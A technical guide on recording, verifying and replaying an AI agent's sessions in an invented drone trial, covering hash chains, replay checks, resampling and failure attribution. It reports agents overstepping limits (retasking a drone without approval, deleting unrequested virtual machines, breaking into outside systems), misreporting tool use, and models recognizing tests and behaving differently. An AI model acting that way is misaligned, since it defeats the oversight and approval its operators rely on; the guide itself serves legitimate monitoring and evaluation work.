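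However, this method makes the record depend on a second archive, so the testers should make their own copies of the files before the trial instead of trusting a shared folder at headquarters. They should also use the method only for text or images that the harness passes on unchanged.

Short retrieved passages aren't worth the risk. A 500-word passage is about 3 KB, which takes less than two seconds to send.

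A contractor may also propose summarizing tool results, which account for 62.6% of the tokens in the programming sessions that *AttnCompress* (2026) analyzed. But tool results contain exact values that the agent later uses, such as file paths and identifiers. In preliminary experiments for *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), changing one character in such a value could make a later action invalid. If a summary turned "drone 14" into "drone 4", its length would not reveal the error, and testers who resampled from it would be studying a different decision.

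### Sending a digest and carrying the disk

The disk can hold everything, so the brigade can keep the full record on the vehicle and send only a digest. For each call, the digest could list the session and call number, the time, the tool the agent called, the permission decision, the token count and a hash of the context. At 200 bytes per call, the digest would total 480 KB a day and take four minutes to send. The testers in the rear could then count calls, notice gaps and see that the agent had retasked a drone without approval.

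The testers couldn't replay anything from the digest, but they could ask for the session they need. The text of one session, stored once, takes just over three minutes to send. Its 20 images take another five and a half hours, so the testers should ask for the images near call 38 first.

A digest that contains hashes can still reveal secrets. Yu and colleagues warn that plain hashes can show when two records contain the same text and let someone test guesses about it. An enemy who obtained the digest could hash a short list of likely orders and look for a match. The recorder can prevent this by mixing a secret value into each hash.

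The brigade should bring disks back regularly, because if the vehicle is lost before anyone collects the disk, the full text is lost too. A driver who takes two hours to deliver a day's 1.6 GB moves data at about 1.8 megabits per second, more than 100 times the assumed share of the link. The brigade needs at least two sets of disks so that recording never stops, and the vehicle should keep its own copy until staff at the rear have checked theirs.

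Carrying disks requires fuel and an escort, delays every inquiry by hours or days, and sends a complete copy of the record by road. That copy may contain passwords as well as plans. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 sessions from one developer's five months of work with agents and found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of them. About half of the affected records were the agents' own messages, and nearly all the rest were instructions to tools. The disks therefore need encryption, and the unit should change any password that appears on them.

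*Soei* also describes software that turned 76.1 MB of transcripts into a 15.2 MB ledger and removed password-like strings before saving it. Such a ledger would be safer to send than the transcripts, but like any redacted copy, it can't replace them for resampling.

### Buffers, triggers and random selection

A rolling buffer keeps the most recent data and overwrites older data, unless a trigger causes the recorder to save the buffer's contents. The invented trial doesn't need a rolling buffer for text, but it might for video. At 4 megabits per second each, ten drones would produce 216 GB of video in a 12-hour day and fill a 1 TB disk in less than five days. The recorder could instead hold the last 30 minutes of video from each drone and save it, along with the next 10 minutes, whenever the agent retasks a drone.

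The buffer has to reach back far enough to include whatever caused the behavior. In the invented session, a text buffer covering the 20 calls before the retasking would start at call 18 and miss the officer's instruction at call 6, "ask me before every move". If a contractor insists on buffering text, the buffer should hold every open session from its first call.

Triggers save only the kinds of events someone thought of in advance. A trigger for "retasking with no approval on file" wouldn't fire if the harness had wrongly logged an approval. Even a perfect trigger can't show how often the agent misbehaves, because it saves the times the agent went ahead and discards the times it waited. Suppose the agent has 300 chances during the trial to retask a drone without approval and takes six. The triggered record would contain only those six violations, so readers couldn't calculate the actual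 rate of 2% from it.

Recording a random share of sessions in full preserves the uneventful moments. If testers recorded a tenth of the sessions, they would capture about 30 of the 300 chances but would probably miss most of the incidents. If the six violations happened in six different sessions, the chance of recording none of them would be 0.9⁶, or 53%.

The two methods work well together. The trigger finds the six violations, and we can estimate from the random sessions that there were about 30 × 10 = 300 chances, which gives the correct rate of 2%. The record must state why the recorder saved each session, because mixing the triggered sessions into the random sample would make violations look far more common than they are.

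Sessions have to be selected at random, since an officer who picks "typical" ones may avoid the embarrassing ones. All recorders on the vehicle can select the same sessions if each computes a number from the session's identifier by the same rule and keeps the session when the number falls in the lowest tenth of its range.

The brigade can use random sampling for sending as well as for storage. Sending the full text of four randomly chosen sessions takes 13 minutes a day. If the vehicle is later destroyed, the testers will still have a small, unbiased sample, along with the digest and any incident sessions they requested.

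### How flight testers divide the load

Flight testers have long collected more data than a radio can carry. They commonly record all of it on the aircraft and transmit only what engineers on the ground need during the flight, for example to stop a dangerous maneuver. They study the full recording after landing.

US test ranges share a set of telemetry standards called IRIG 106, from the Range Commanders Council (RCC). Its Chapter 10, *Digital Recording Standard* (2022), covers the recorder. According to the standard, test programs had used many proprietary data formats, each needing its own decoding software, which took a lot of time and money to write and check. The ranges began using solid-state recorders in the late 1990s, and a committee then drew up a common format. For the radio link, RCC's notes on the 2015 edition of IRIG 106 list a new chapter on sending packets of telemetry to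 the ground.

Under the standard, a crew can retrieve a recording by removing the memory module, if the recorder has one, or by taking the whole recorder to a ground station. The standard doesn't prescribe the size of the module or recorder, or the kind of memory, so a range can buy newer hardware and still read the files. It also includes procedures for declassifying the memory.

Several of its rules would suit an agent's record. A recorder may process data internally, for instance to correct errors, but it must reverse the processing when someone downloads the data. The brigade's contractor could likewise store repeated text only once and compress it, as long as the testers receive complete contexts. The standard also requires time stamps in the data and has separate rules for original and modified recordings, which a unit could copy for its redacted versions.

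It lists inputs such as aircraft data buses, video and analog signals, but not the contexts or outputs of a language model. A brigade could borrow the procedures but would still have to agree with its contractor on a format for the agent's text.

### What to give up first and last

If the brigade can't keep or retrieve everything, it should drop items in this order. The sizes assume 523 output tokens per call, the average in Zhu and colleagues' sessions.

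1. **Expert choices in a mixture-of-experts model.** They take about 400 MB a day for the output tokens alone, and resampling works without them.
2. **Video the agent never received.** It is the largest item, and the buffer still covers the minutes around each retasking. Drone and exercise-control logs can often show where a drone went.
3. **Full-size originals of images.** If the recorder has the smaller copy that the model received, testers can resample the call. They lose the ability to see which details the shrinking removed.
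4. **Token probabilities.** The five most likely tokens at each position take about 50 MB a day, three times as much as the text. Testers can estimate the same tendencies by resampling if they have the model. If a vendor may retire it, this item belongs just above the sixth.
5. **Images the model received in ordinary sessions.** Dropping them saves most of the remaining 1.6 GB, but testers can no longer resample calls that included an image. The recorder should keep the images in a random share of sessions.
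6. **Text of ordinary sessions outside the random share.** This saves at most about 14 MB a day and breaks the sample requirement, so it makes sense only when the link is the sole way to get the record out. Estimates of how often the agent waits for approval become less precise.
7. **Text of the randomly chosen sessions.** Without these, testers can't learn how often the agent had a chance to act without approval and didn't take it.
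8. **Complete sessions in which the agent retasked a drone.** Without them, testers can't investigate an incident by resampling or edited replay.
9. **The digest, officers' approvals, sampling settings and hashes of the model and harness.** Together these take well under 1 MB a day, so dropping them would save almost nothing. Without them, testers wouldn't know which model to resample, whether an officer had approved the move, or how many calls were missing.

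## Checking that the record is complete and can be replayed

Testers should check whether a record is good enough before they need it to investigate an incident. They can do this in five steps: count the entries, confirm that nobody has changed them, rebuild the contexts, re-execute the sessions, and rerun a sample of calls on the model. This order saves time because a fault found in an early step often explains failures in later ones. For example, a missing message will also cause errors in every rebuilt context that should contain it.

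Testers should run all five checks during a rehearsal, when the contractor can still repair the recorder, and again after the trial. During the rehearsal, they should also deliberately damage a copy of the record, for instance by deleting one call and changing a word in another, to see whether the checks detect the damage.

### Counting sessions and calls

The harness should number each call before passing it to the recorder. If the recorder assigned the numbers, a call that never reached it would leave no gap in the sequence. The harness should also close each session with an entry that states the total number of calls, because numbering alone can't reveal a loss at the end. If the record of a 60-call session breaks off at call 52, it looks like a complete record of a shorter session.

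If a whole session is missing, the numbers in the other sessions will show no gap. Testers can notice the loss only if they have a list of expected sessions from a source other than the recorder, such as the approval interface's login times or an observer's notes. In the invented trial, that list should have 40 sessions a day.

Testers should then compare the log with the inference server's own list of requests, matching individual calls rather than just totals. A log with one duplicate and one missing call would still have the correct total of 2,400 calls.

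An experiment by Khatchadourian shows the value of a second list of tool calls, kept by the software that runs the tools. Two models worked through small accounting cases in 48 runs, and he then deleted the first tool call, or all of them, from copies of the records. Repeated runs of the same case still agreed perfectly with each other, and a format check accepted every damaged record. A check for tools that the task required flagged only 24 of the 48 records, while comparison with the second list flagged all 48. The comparison depends on the two lists being separate, since a call missing from both would go unnoticed.

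### A hash chain in three entries

The second check looks for changes made after the recorder wrote an entry. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here are three entries from the invented trial, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call 37: agent requests the drone list | 0000 | 4f1c |
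| 2 | Call 38: agent retasks drone 4 | 4f1c | 9b27 |
| 3 | Call 39: agent reports to the officer | 9b27 | d06e |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "agent requests approval". Its hash becomes 71a5, which doesn't match the 9b27 in entry 3. The forger can write 71a5 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's own hash, and the testers will notice the change if they copied the original hash, d06e, elsewhere beforehand. A real hash is often 32 bytes long, so the brigade could send the latest one to the rear every few minutes, even over a slow radio.

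A matching chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since the testers copied the last hash, but not that the recorder logged everything. If the recorder had missed call 38, the entry for call 39 would contain the hash of the entry for call 37, and the chain would still match.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a chain built for agents and reports its overhead. With all its protections on, the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. At one event per model call, the invented trial would need about 1.2 MB of storage and a tenth of a second of recording time a day. These figures come mostly from simulated workloads on one computer.

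They also edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. Storing a combined hash for every 100 entries exposed these changes too. A complete second version of the log, with its own consistent chain, could be detected only by comparing it with hashes published elsewhere. The system publishes these hashes on a blockchain, but Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

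The paper states that completeness is not a goal of the system. The system also leaves out the model's reasoning and records hashes of retrieved sources, so a brigade could use it alongside a full record of contexts but not in place of one.

### Rebuilding every context

An unchanged record is of little use if its stored parts don't fit back together. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) treats these two properties separately. A prototype of the design's core passed tests of both, but Tallam has not yet evaluated the full system with a live agent.

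For each call, the testers rebuild the context and compare its hash with the one the proxy took from the raw request in the field. The proxy has to take its hash before the recorder splits the request, because a hash computed afterwards from the stored parts would match even if one of the parts was wrong.

In the invented trial, 2,352 of one day's 2,400 contexts rebuild correctly, or 98%. The 48 failures all fall in three sessions:

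| Session | Calls whose contexts fail | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 41 to 60 | 20 |
| 19 | 45 to 60 | 16 |
| 33 | 49 to 60 | 12 |

All 48 failures are in three sessions, each of which lost one message that every later context contained. The other 37 sessions are fully usable, including the one with the drone incident. If the failures had been scattered at random, only about 12 of the 40 sessions would have been intact, so testers should report the number of complete sessions as well as the percentage of good contexts. The three damaged sessions still have 132 good contexts, which testers can resample one at a time.

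The day still fails the sample requirement, which allows at most 1% of calls to be incomplete. The testers should also check whether the three losses fell in the busiest hours, because the 37 good sessions would then make the day look calmer than it was.

A matching hash doesn't rule out a cut made after the proxy, so the testers should compare token counts as well.

### Re-executing sessions

Rebuilding checks the stored text, while re-execution checks whether the testers also have the right harness, configuration and outside inputs. The testers can start looking for a problem at the first request whose hash differs from the recorded one. Re-execution makes no model calls, so the testers can run it on all 37 complete sessions.

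Teams that plan edited replays must also test the simulated tools by sending them the recorded tool calls and comparing the results with the recorded ones. How often the results agree depends on what counts as a match. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) repeated 11,702 recorded actions of programming agents in fresh copies of their working environments. The return code, which mainly shows whether a command succeeded, was the same in 99.99% of cases.

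Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, used a stricter comparison and got a worse result. They reran the code from 71 failed sessions in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents, and required each rerun to produce the same printed text, database changes and test verdict as the original. Only 42 sessions passed, but 68 passed when they reset the random number generator before every step.

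Of the 29 sessions that failed without the reset, 25 stopped at text that varied with the expiry of a login token. Liu and Lu ran the rest of the recorded code anyway, and 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict; they couldn't determine the result for the other one. In the remaining four failed sessions, the text and the verdict matched but the database contents did not. Comparing only verdicts would have missed those four, while rejecting every difference in text would have thrown out 24 replays that reached the right end state. In the drone session, a different time stamp may be harmless to the simulated tools but still matter in the model's context, where the agent could react to it.

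Two replays can pass every comparison and still diverge later. In one AppWorld session, both versions matched, but the next identical request for a password reset code wrote different data in each because their random number generators were in different states. The brigade should save the state of any random number generator in its simulated tools before letting an agent continue live.

### Reading a match rate

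In the last check, testers draw calls to the model at random and rerun each one with its recorded context and sampling settings but a new seed. The match rate is the share of reruns that choose the recorded action.

A perfect record doesn't give a match rate of 100%, because the model draws its output at random. If $p_i(a)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in context $i$, two independent draws choose the same action with probability

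$$\sum_a p_i(a)^2$$

If the model requests approval with probability 73.1% and retasks the drone with probability 26.9%, two independent samples choose the same action 0.731² + 0.269² ≈ 61% of the time. When one action has a probability of 98%, they match 96% of the time.

The recorded action is one sample from the model's distribution. If the context, model and settings are right, it should agree with a rerun about as often as two reruns agree with each other. Testers can measure this baseline by rerunning each call twice. If the reruns follow a distribution $q_i$ that differs from the field distribution $p_i$, the match probability becomes $\sum_a p_i(a)\,q_i(a)$, which is usually below the baseline. It can also be above the baseline. For example, if the field server used temperature 0 and the testers use temperature 1, the recorded action is always the model's most probable one, and reruns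 agree with it more often than with each other. A clear gap in either direction therefore suggests that the context, model or settings may be wrong.

Baselines vary widely. In Gonuguntla's experiment, agents continued from a point about 30% of the way through a recorded session, at temperature zero. The table gives the share of cases in which the first new action was the same as the recorded one:

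| Recorded model | Same model continues | Other model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, 4-bit | 94% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8-bit | 65% | 26% |

A match rate of 65% would be normal for the smaller model on that server but alarming for the larger one, so no fixed pass mark would suit both.

The baseline also depends on what counts as the same action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models, running each ten times on each of 19 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated runs scored 0.87 for similarity of tool order but 0.69 for consistency of the tools' arguments, and the final texts were identical less than 5% of the time. The brigade's testers could compare the tool, the drone and the destination, and ignore the wording of any comment. If they compared only tool names, retasking drone 4 and retasking drone 7 would count as the same action, and if they compared full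 text, a reworded comment would count as a different one. They should choose the rule before they see the results, or they may be tempted to drop whichever fields disagree.

In the invented trial, the testers pick 300 calls at random from the 2,352 good contexts and rerun each one twice. The first rerun matches the recorded action in 276 calls, or 92%, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.6%. The two reruns match each other in 279, or 93%. The one-point difference is well within chance, so there is no sign of a wrong model or a missing input. If the reruns had matched each other 99% of the time, the same 92% match with the record would have suggested a fault.

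The interval treats the calls as independent, but calls from the same session resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. A sample of this size also can't reveal a small fault. An input missing from the record that matters in only 2% of calls would lower the match rate by at most two percentage points.

The comparison with the baseline is valid only for calls picked at random. The testers know about call 38 because the agent did something unusual there. If the agent retasks the drone in only 2% of runs from that context, about 98 of 100 reruns will fail to match, even with a perfect record. Testers who pick calls for their surprising actions would therefore get a low match rate and might wrongly blame the recorder.

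### Verifying which model produced an output

When the match rate is too low but the contexts rebuild correctly, testers should suspect the model, its settings, or something that changed between the proxy and the model. The vendor's label isn't enough to confirm which model is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier test in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that were inconsistent with the developer's original files.

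Testers can directly check the recorded tokens from the model on the vehicle's own server with a method from *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Many servers add random noise, generated from the seed, to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. Testers can recreate that noise from the recorded seed. They then run the recorded context and output through a trusted copy of the model and compute which token it would have picked at each position. The copy computes each pick from the recorded text before it, so an early difference doesn't affect later positions.

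When the setup was correct, over 98% of tokens matched. The method distinguished a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect), which may be less than the output of one call. Smaller faults needed more text to detect. For example, detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 could take a few thousand tokens, and for one of the three models it was unreliable when the outputs came from different types of GPU.

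Testers can't do this for a hosted model whose files they don't have. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) offers a test called LINEUP that needs only text. The tester sends the recorded history to the official model four times. A classifier scores how typical the recorded reply and the four new ones are of that model, and the test ranks the recorded reply among the new ones. If the official model wrote the recorded reply, every rank is equally likely. The test combines the ranks of several recorded replies, which are suspicious if they repeatedly come last.

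After four replies, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and caught 81% of 240 sessions in which another model had taken over. These were chat sessions that made almost no use of tools. When Tian collected the comparison replies two to four days late, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. A brigade with a hosted model would therefore have to collect them during the trial, which would take 16 extra calls per session.

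Comparison replies need the same conversation history and settings as the recorded ones, because tests that identify a model from its answers can otherwise flag honest models. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), LLMmap, an older test that uses a few set questions, had a false positive rate of 3% and a false negative rate of 5%. But when Tian put such questions to honest models after a long conversation and compared the answers with those from fresh conversations, the test flagged 35 to 100% of sessions, depending on the model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that three of the six tests they tried rejected every honest service that had only switched off the model's reasoning.

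### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Likely fault | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Call numbers skip | Entries lost after the harness numbered them | Look for the copy on the vehicle |
| Server lists calls that the log lacks, with no gap in the numbers | Calls that bypassed the harness's numbering or the recorder | Check for a second route to the model |
| The chain breaks at one entry | Someone changed the entry, or the disk damaged it | Compare it with another copy |
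| Contexts fail from one call to the end of a session | One stored part is missing or damaged | Find the first new part in the first failed context |
| Every context fails | The rebuilding program formats requests differently | Compare one rebuilt request with the proxy's raw copy |
| Re-execution stops at the first call | Wrong harness version or configuration, or a live clock | Compare the two requests line by line |
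| Match rate is below the baseline everywhere | Wrong model, adapter or settings | Check the file hashes and the applied settings |
| Match rate is below the baseline in a few sessions | Input that the server cut, or an image stored only as a link | Compare token counts for those sessions |
| Match rate is above the baseline | Reruns are more random than the original calls | Check the temperature and cut-offs |

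## Estimating the agent's tendencies from recorded moments

The unapproved retasking at call 38 shows that the agent can act without approval, but testers can learn almost nothing from one event about how often it would. They can estimate a rate by resampling the call. In the invented trial, they resample it 200 times on the vehicle's model, and the agent retasks the drone without approval in 18 draws (9%).

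Another 200 draws would probably give a slightly different number, so testers should report an interval with the rate. The Wilson interval suits rare events:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of draws, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A simpler textbook formula can give impossible results when few draws go wrong, such as a lower limit below zero when two in 200 do.

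The testers then take the retrieved paragraph in which headquarters orders the staff not to delay reconnaissance of the river crossing, replace it with neutral text of the same length, and resample again.

| Context of call 38 | Unapproved retaskings | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5.8% to 13.8% |
| Without the paragraph | 2 of 200 | 1% | 0.3% to 3.6% |

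The paragraph clearly matters, since the intervals don't overlap. The testers still don't know whether the agent responded to the urgency or to the mention of the river crossing, but they could find out with further edits.

If the recorder had lost the paragraph, the testers would have measured a rate of 1%, concluded that the agent was nearly safe and attributed the incident to bad luck. At the actual rate of 9%, the chance of at least one unapproved retasking would be 61% if the same situation arose ten times.

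A sample of only 20 draws might not have shown the difference. Two retaskings would give an interval of 2.8% to 30.1%, and none would give an interval of 0% to 16.1%.

### How Causal Agent Replay finds the decisive step

The agent may have decided to move the drone well before call 38. *Causal Agent Replay*, the method and open-source software that Shah describes, looks for the step at which the outcome was settled. It changes one thing at a chosen step, lets the agent continue from there, and scores the result. There are five possible changes, which Shah calls interventions:

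| Intervention | What the tester does at the chosen step | Example from the drone session |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Lets the model choose again from the same context | Redraw call 38 |
| Force an action | Replaces the model's action | Make the agent request approval |
| Replace a result | Changes what a tool returned | Turn "approval service offline" into "approval refused" |
| Edit the context | Changes the earlier history | Remove the paragraph about the river crossing |
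| Swap the model | Uses another model from this step on | Try the uncompressed original |

To find the decisive step, the software goes through the session one step at a time. It keeps the recorded actions before that step, has the model choose again there, and continues the session many times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes in these new runs with the outcome of the recorded run.

This comparison has a trap, because resampling an early step also redraws every later one. Suppose that in another invented session the agent decides at call 35 to move a drone and report it afterwards, and carries out this plan at call 38. The testers resample five calls and continue the session 100 times from each:

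| Call resampled | Continuations that end in an unapproved retasking |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8 of 100 |
| 25 | 11 of 100 |
| 35 | 9 of 100 |
| 36 | 100 of 100 |
| 38 | 100 of 100 |

Call 10 looks as important as call 35, although the agent only read fuel levels there. Resampling from call 10 makes the retasking rare because the agent then reaches call 35 again and usually makes a different plan. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling still has a statistically clear effect, which he calls the point of commitment. This is call 35 in this session, but it was call 38 itself in the original incident, because 91% of the draws there avoided the retasking.

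### Sharing the blame between two steps

Some failures require two mistakes. For example, an agent might switch the approval check to "automatic" at call 20 and send an order without asking at call 38, where either mistake alone would have been harmless. If testers keep one mistake in place and redraw the agent's action at the other call, each mistake looks fully responsible, but if they redraw both actions, neither mistake seems to matter much on its own.

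Shah divides the blame among the steps using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result. Each step's share is the amount that fixing it at its recorded action adds to the failure rate, averaged over every order in which the steps could be fixed.

In his two-step test, a redrawn step goes wrong again with probability 0.3 (the value implied by his exact total). The run fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time when both steps are redrawn, 30% when one is kept as recorded, and always when both are kept. Keeping a step adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate if it is the first one kept and 70 if it is the second, or 45.5 on average. The two steps' average shares add up to 91 points, the full rise from 9% to 100%.

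The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps, and about zero for a third step that played no part. Resampling one step at a time would have given effects of 91 and 70 points, far more than the total available.

In another synthetic test, the second of three steps decided the outcome. The software identified it, and resampling after that step had no significant effect. These tests show that the calculations work when the answer is built into the test, but they are tiny compared with a session of 60 calls. Shah reports no accuracy figure for real failed sessions.

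Shah also lists several limits. A step's effect includes everything that follows from it, so it doesn't isolate the step's direct influence. If a language model scores the outcomes, its errors add noise, so for any result that people will rely on he prefers fixed rules, such as "no approval on file when the order was sent". Dividing blame among many steps takes a lot of computation, because 38 steps can be fixed or redrawn in about 275 billion combinations, so the software samples a limited number of orderings of the steps instead.

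Real tools with side effects are out of scope. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools that give repeatable results, and the brigade would need simulated drone tools too.

### Finding the step by reading the transcript

Asking a language model to read the transcript takes much less compute than resampling every call. The model's performance is usually measured by step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which it picks the earliest step at fault. The 2025 baseline for step accuracy is Shah's figure of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) treats naming the right agent as a separate, coarser measure.

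Newer methods do better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, compared several on the benchmark's 184 failures, 58 of which come from hand-built systems with longer sessions:

| Method | All failures | Shorter, automated sessions | Longer, hand-built sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the transcript | 16.3% | 18.3% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the transcript | 32.6% | 38.9% | 19.0% |
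| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 50.0% | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| FAMAS | 29.3% | 23.8% | 41.4% |

DuoTrace, the paper's own method, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It then ranks the steps of a failed run by how unusual they are and passes the most unusual fifth to a language model, along with the neighboring steps. Combined with CORRECT, an existing method for finding failures, it reached 50.0%, the best overall result in the comparison.

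FAMAS did best on the long sessions and, unlike the others, also uses replays of the task. It led by six cases in only 58 sessions, so the result is suggestive at most.

A brigade can use a reader's guess to choose which calls to resample first, but shouldn't treat the guess as a finding. These benchmark runs failed by giving a wrong answer, which is harder to spot than an unapproved retasking, though the step that led to the retasking may be just as hard to find.

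### Rerunning real conversations

Testers can also resample ordinary moments to learn how a model behaves in general. OpenAI has done this on a large scale. The work followed a December 2025 post by three of its researchers on evaluations built from real conversations with users.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They picked users' messages at random, kept each conversation up to the chosen message, and had a new model write the next response. Another model then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about tool use. After the new model was released, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with it.

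In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half. This method, which uses random conversations, predicted the direction of change in 12 of those cases. A set of prompts that OpenAI had selected because earlier models had failed on them predicted it in seven.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, in only 11 of 20 categories were the reruns more accurate than assuming no change, and on average they were no better. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use a browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

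OpenAI has since also rerun agents' work. For the system card of GPT-5.6 Sol, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI had the model continue programming sessions recorded from the company's employees. GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored real use inside the company. The match between the two results is some of the best evidence that reruns can predict what agents do.

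One of the cases from real use resembles the drone incident. A user had authorized an agent to delete three virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and deleted work on those.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the exercise with 54,218 tasks. It flags actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%), so the newer model looks safer on these tasks.

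The rates are less meaningful than the comparison. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* takes a rate of about 0.25% from a chart in the earlier card. The two cards used different tasks and categories, so a brigade shouldn't expect its own rate to match the rate in either card.

Researchers can also judge real transcripts without rerunning anything, as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* did with 8,600 of them. This method measures what agents have already done, but it can't show how a new model would act in the same situations.

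### Do models recognize a rerun as a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Reruns of real conversations should contain fewer clues than purpose-built tests, and at first they did. The table combines results from Williams and colleagues with those in the Astra card:

| Measure | Real use | Rerun of real use | Purpose-built tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies a transcript as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9 to 100% |
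| GPT-5.2 reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2 to 26.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning shows awareness of a test | 0.76% (several models) | 2.8% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning shows awareness of a test | 0.76% (several models) | 9.6% | 41.1 to 50.6% |

The purpose-built tests in the last row come from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, and may have used a different way of counting.

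For Astra, the rerun keeps its advantage over purpose-built tests but no longer resembles real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test about 13 times as often as the reasoning in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mix of models, so part of the gap may reflect Astra itself. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Excluding those tasks helps only if a model that recognizes a test mentions it in its reasoning.

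The brigade's agent may be able to tell that it is in an exercise even during the original trial. If orders in the trial carry the heading "EXERCISE", every faithful resample will contain the same clue. Testers can remove the heading in an edited replay and see whether the rate of unapproved retasking changes.

### Incidents are picked because they are odd

The 9% applies only to the context of call 38. The testers chose that call because something went wrong there, so the figure can't be used as a rate for the whole trial. The poor predictions from OpenAI's selected prompts illustrate the danger of generalizing from selected cases.

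Discussing its own audits of models, Anthropic says that how much weight a striking transcript deserves depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way outside the audit.

The list of known incidents also depends on how people search. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and a later scan of those found a fourth incident.

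To estimate how often the agent would retask a drone without approval, evaluators can pick random moments when it had the opportunity to do so, from sessions the recorder kept at random. They then resample the agent's action repeatedly at each moment and record how often it retasks a drone without approval. If every such moment in the trial was equally likely to be chosen, the average of these rates estimates the rate across the whole trial.

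Resampling the agent's decisions at recorded moments also reveals near misses. An agent that waited at some moment in the trial might retask the drone in 40 of 100 resamples of that moment. A count of incidents would leave that moment out. A count can also miss the problem entirely, since an agent that fails to wait 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 opportunities without an incident.

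### Many draws from one moment are still one situation

Resampling call 38 another thousand times would shrink the interval further, but the interval reflects only the random variation between samples in that context. It doesn't account for differences between situations, which may be much larger.

Suppose the agent's rate is 50% in one situation out of ten and zero in the others, so that the average is 5%. With a budget of 600 draws, the typical error (one standard error) of the estimated average depends on how the testers spread them:

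| Moments chosen at random | Draws at each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 15 percentage points |
| 30 | 20 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 300 | 2 | 1.1 percentage points |

A formula that treated all 600 draws as independent would give an error of 0.9 points in every row. To estimate an overall rate, testers should therefore use many moments with a few draws each, and take many draws from a single moment only when they want to explain one incident.

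Moments from the same session share most of their context, so 30 moments from three sessions provide less information than 30 from 30 sessions. Testers can allow for this by calculating the interval from the variation between sessions.

### After the first changed action

Testers can resample a single action without new tool results. But if the resampled agent asks for approval, and testers want to know whether it would have given up or tried another route after a refusal, a person or a program has to answer the request.

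Williams and colleagues tested one solution on about 120,000 recorded programming sessions, using a language model to imitate the tools. They gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the program code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. A second model had to pick the real continuation of a session over a simulated one. When the imitator had none of these aids, the second model picked the simulation 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the later test with Astra, the rate was 42.6%.

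Those results come from programming, where a container can hold an exact copy of the code, but no one can make such a copy of a river crossing with the enemy on the far bank. A simulated drone tool may give a language model plausible output and still get the fuel consumption wrong.

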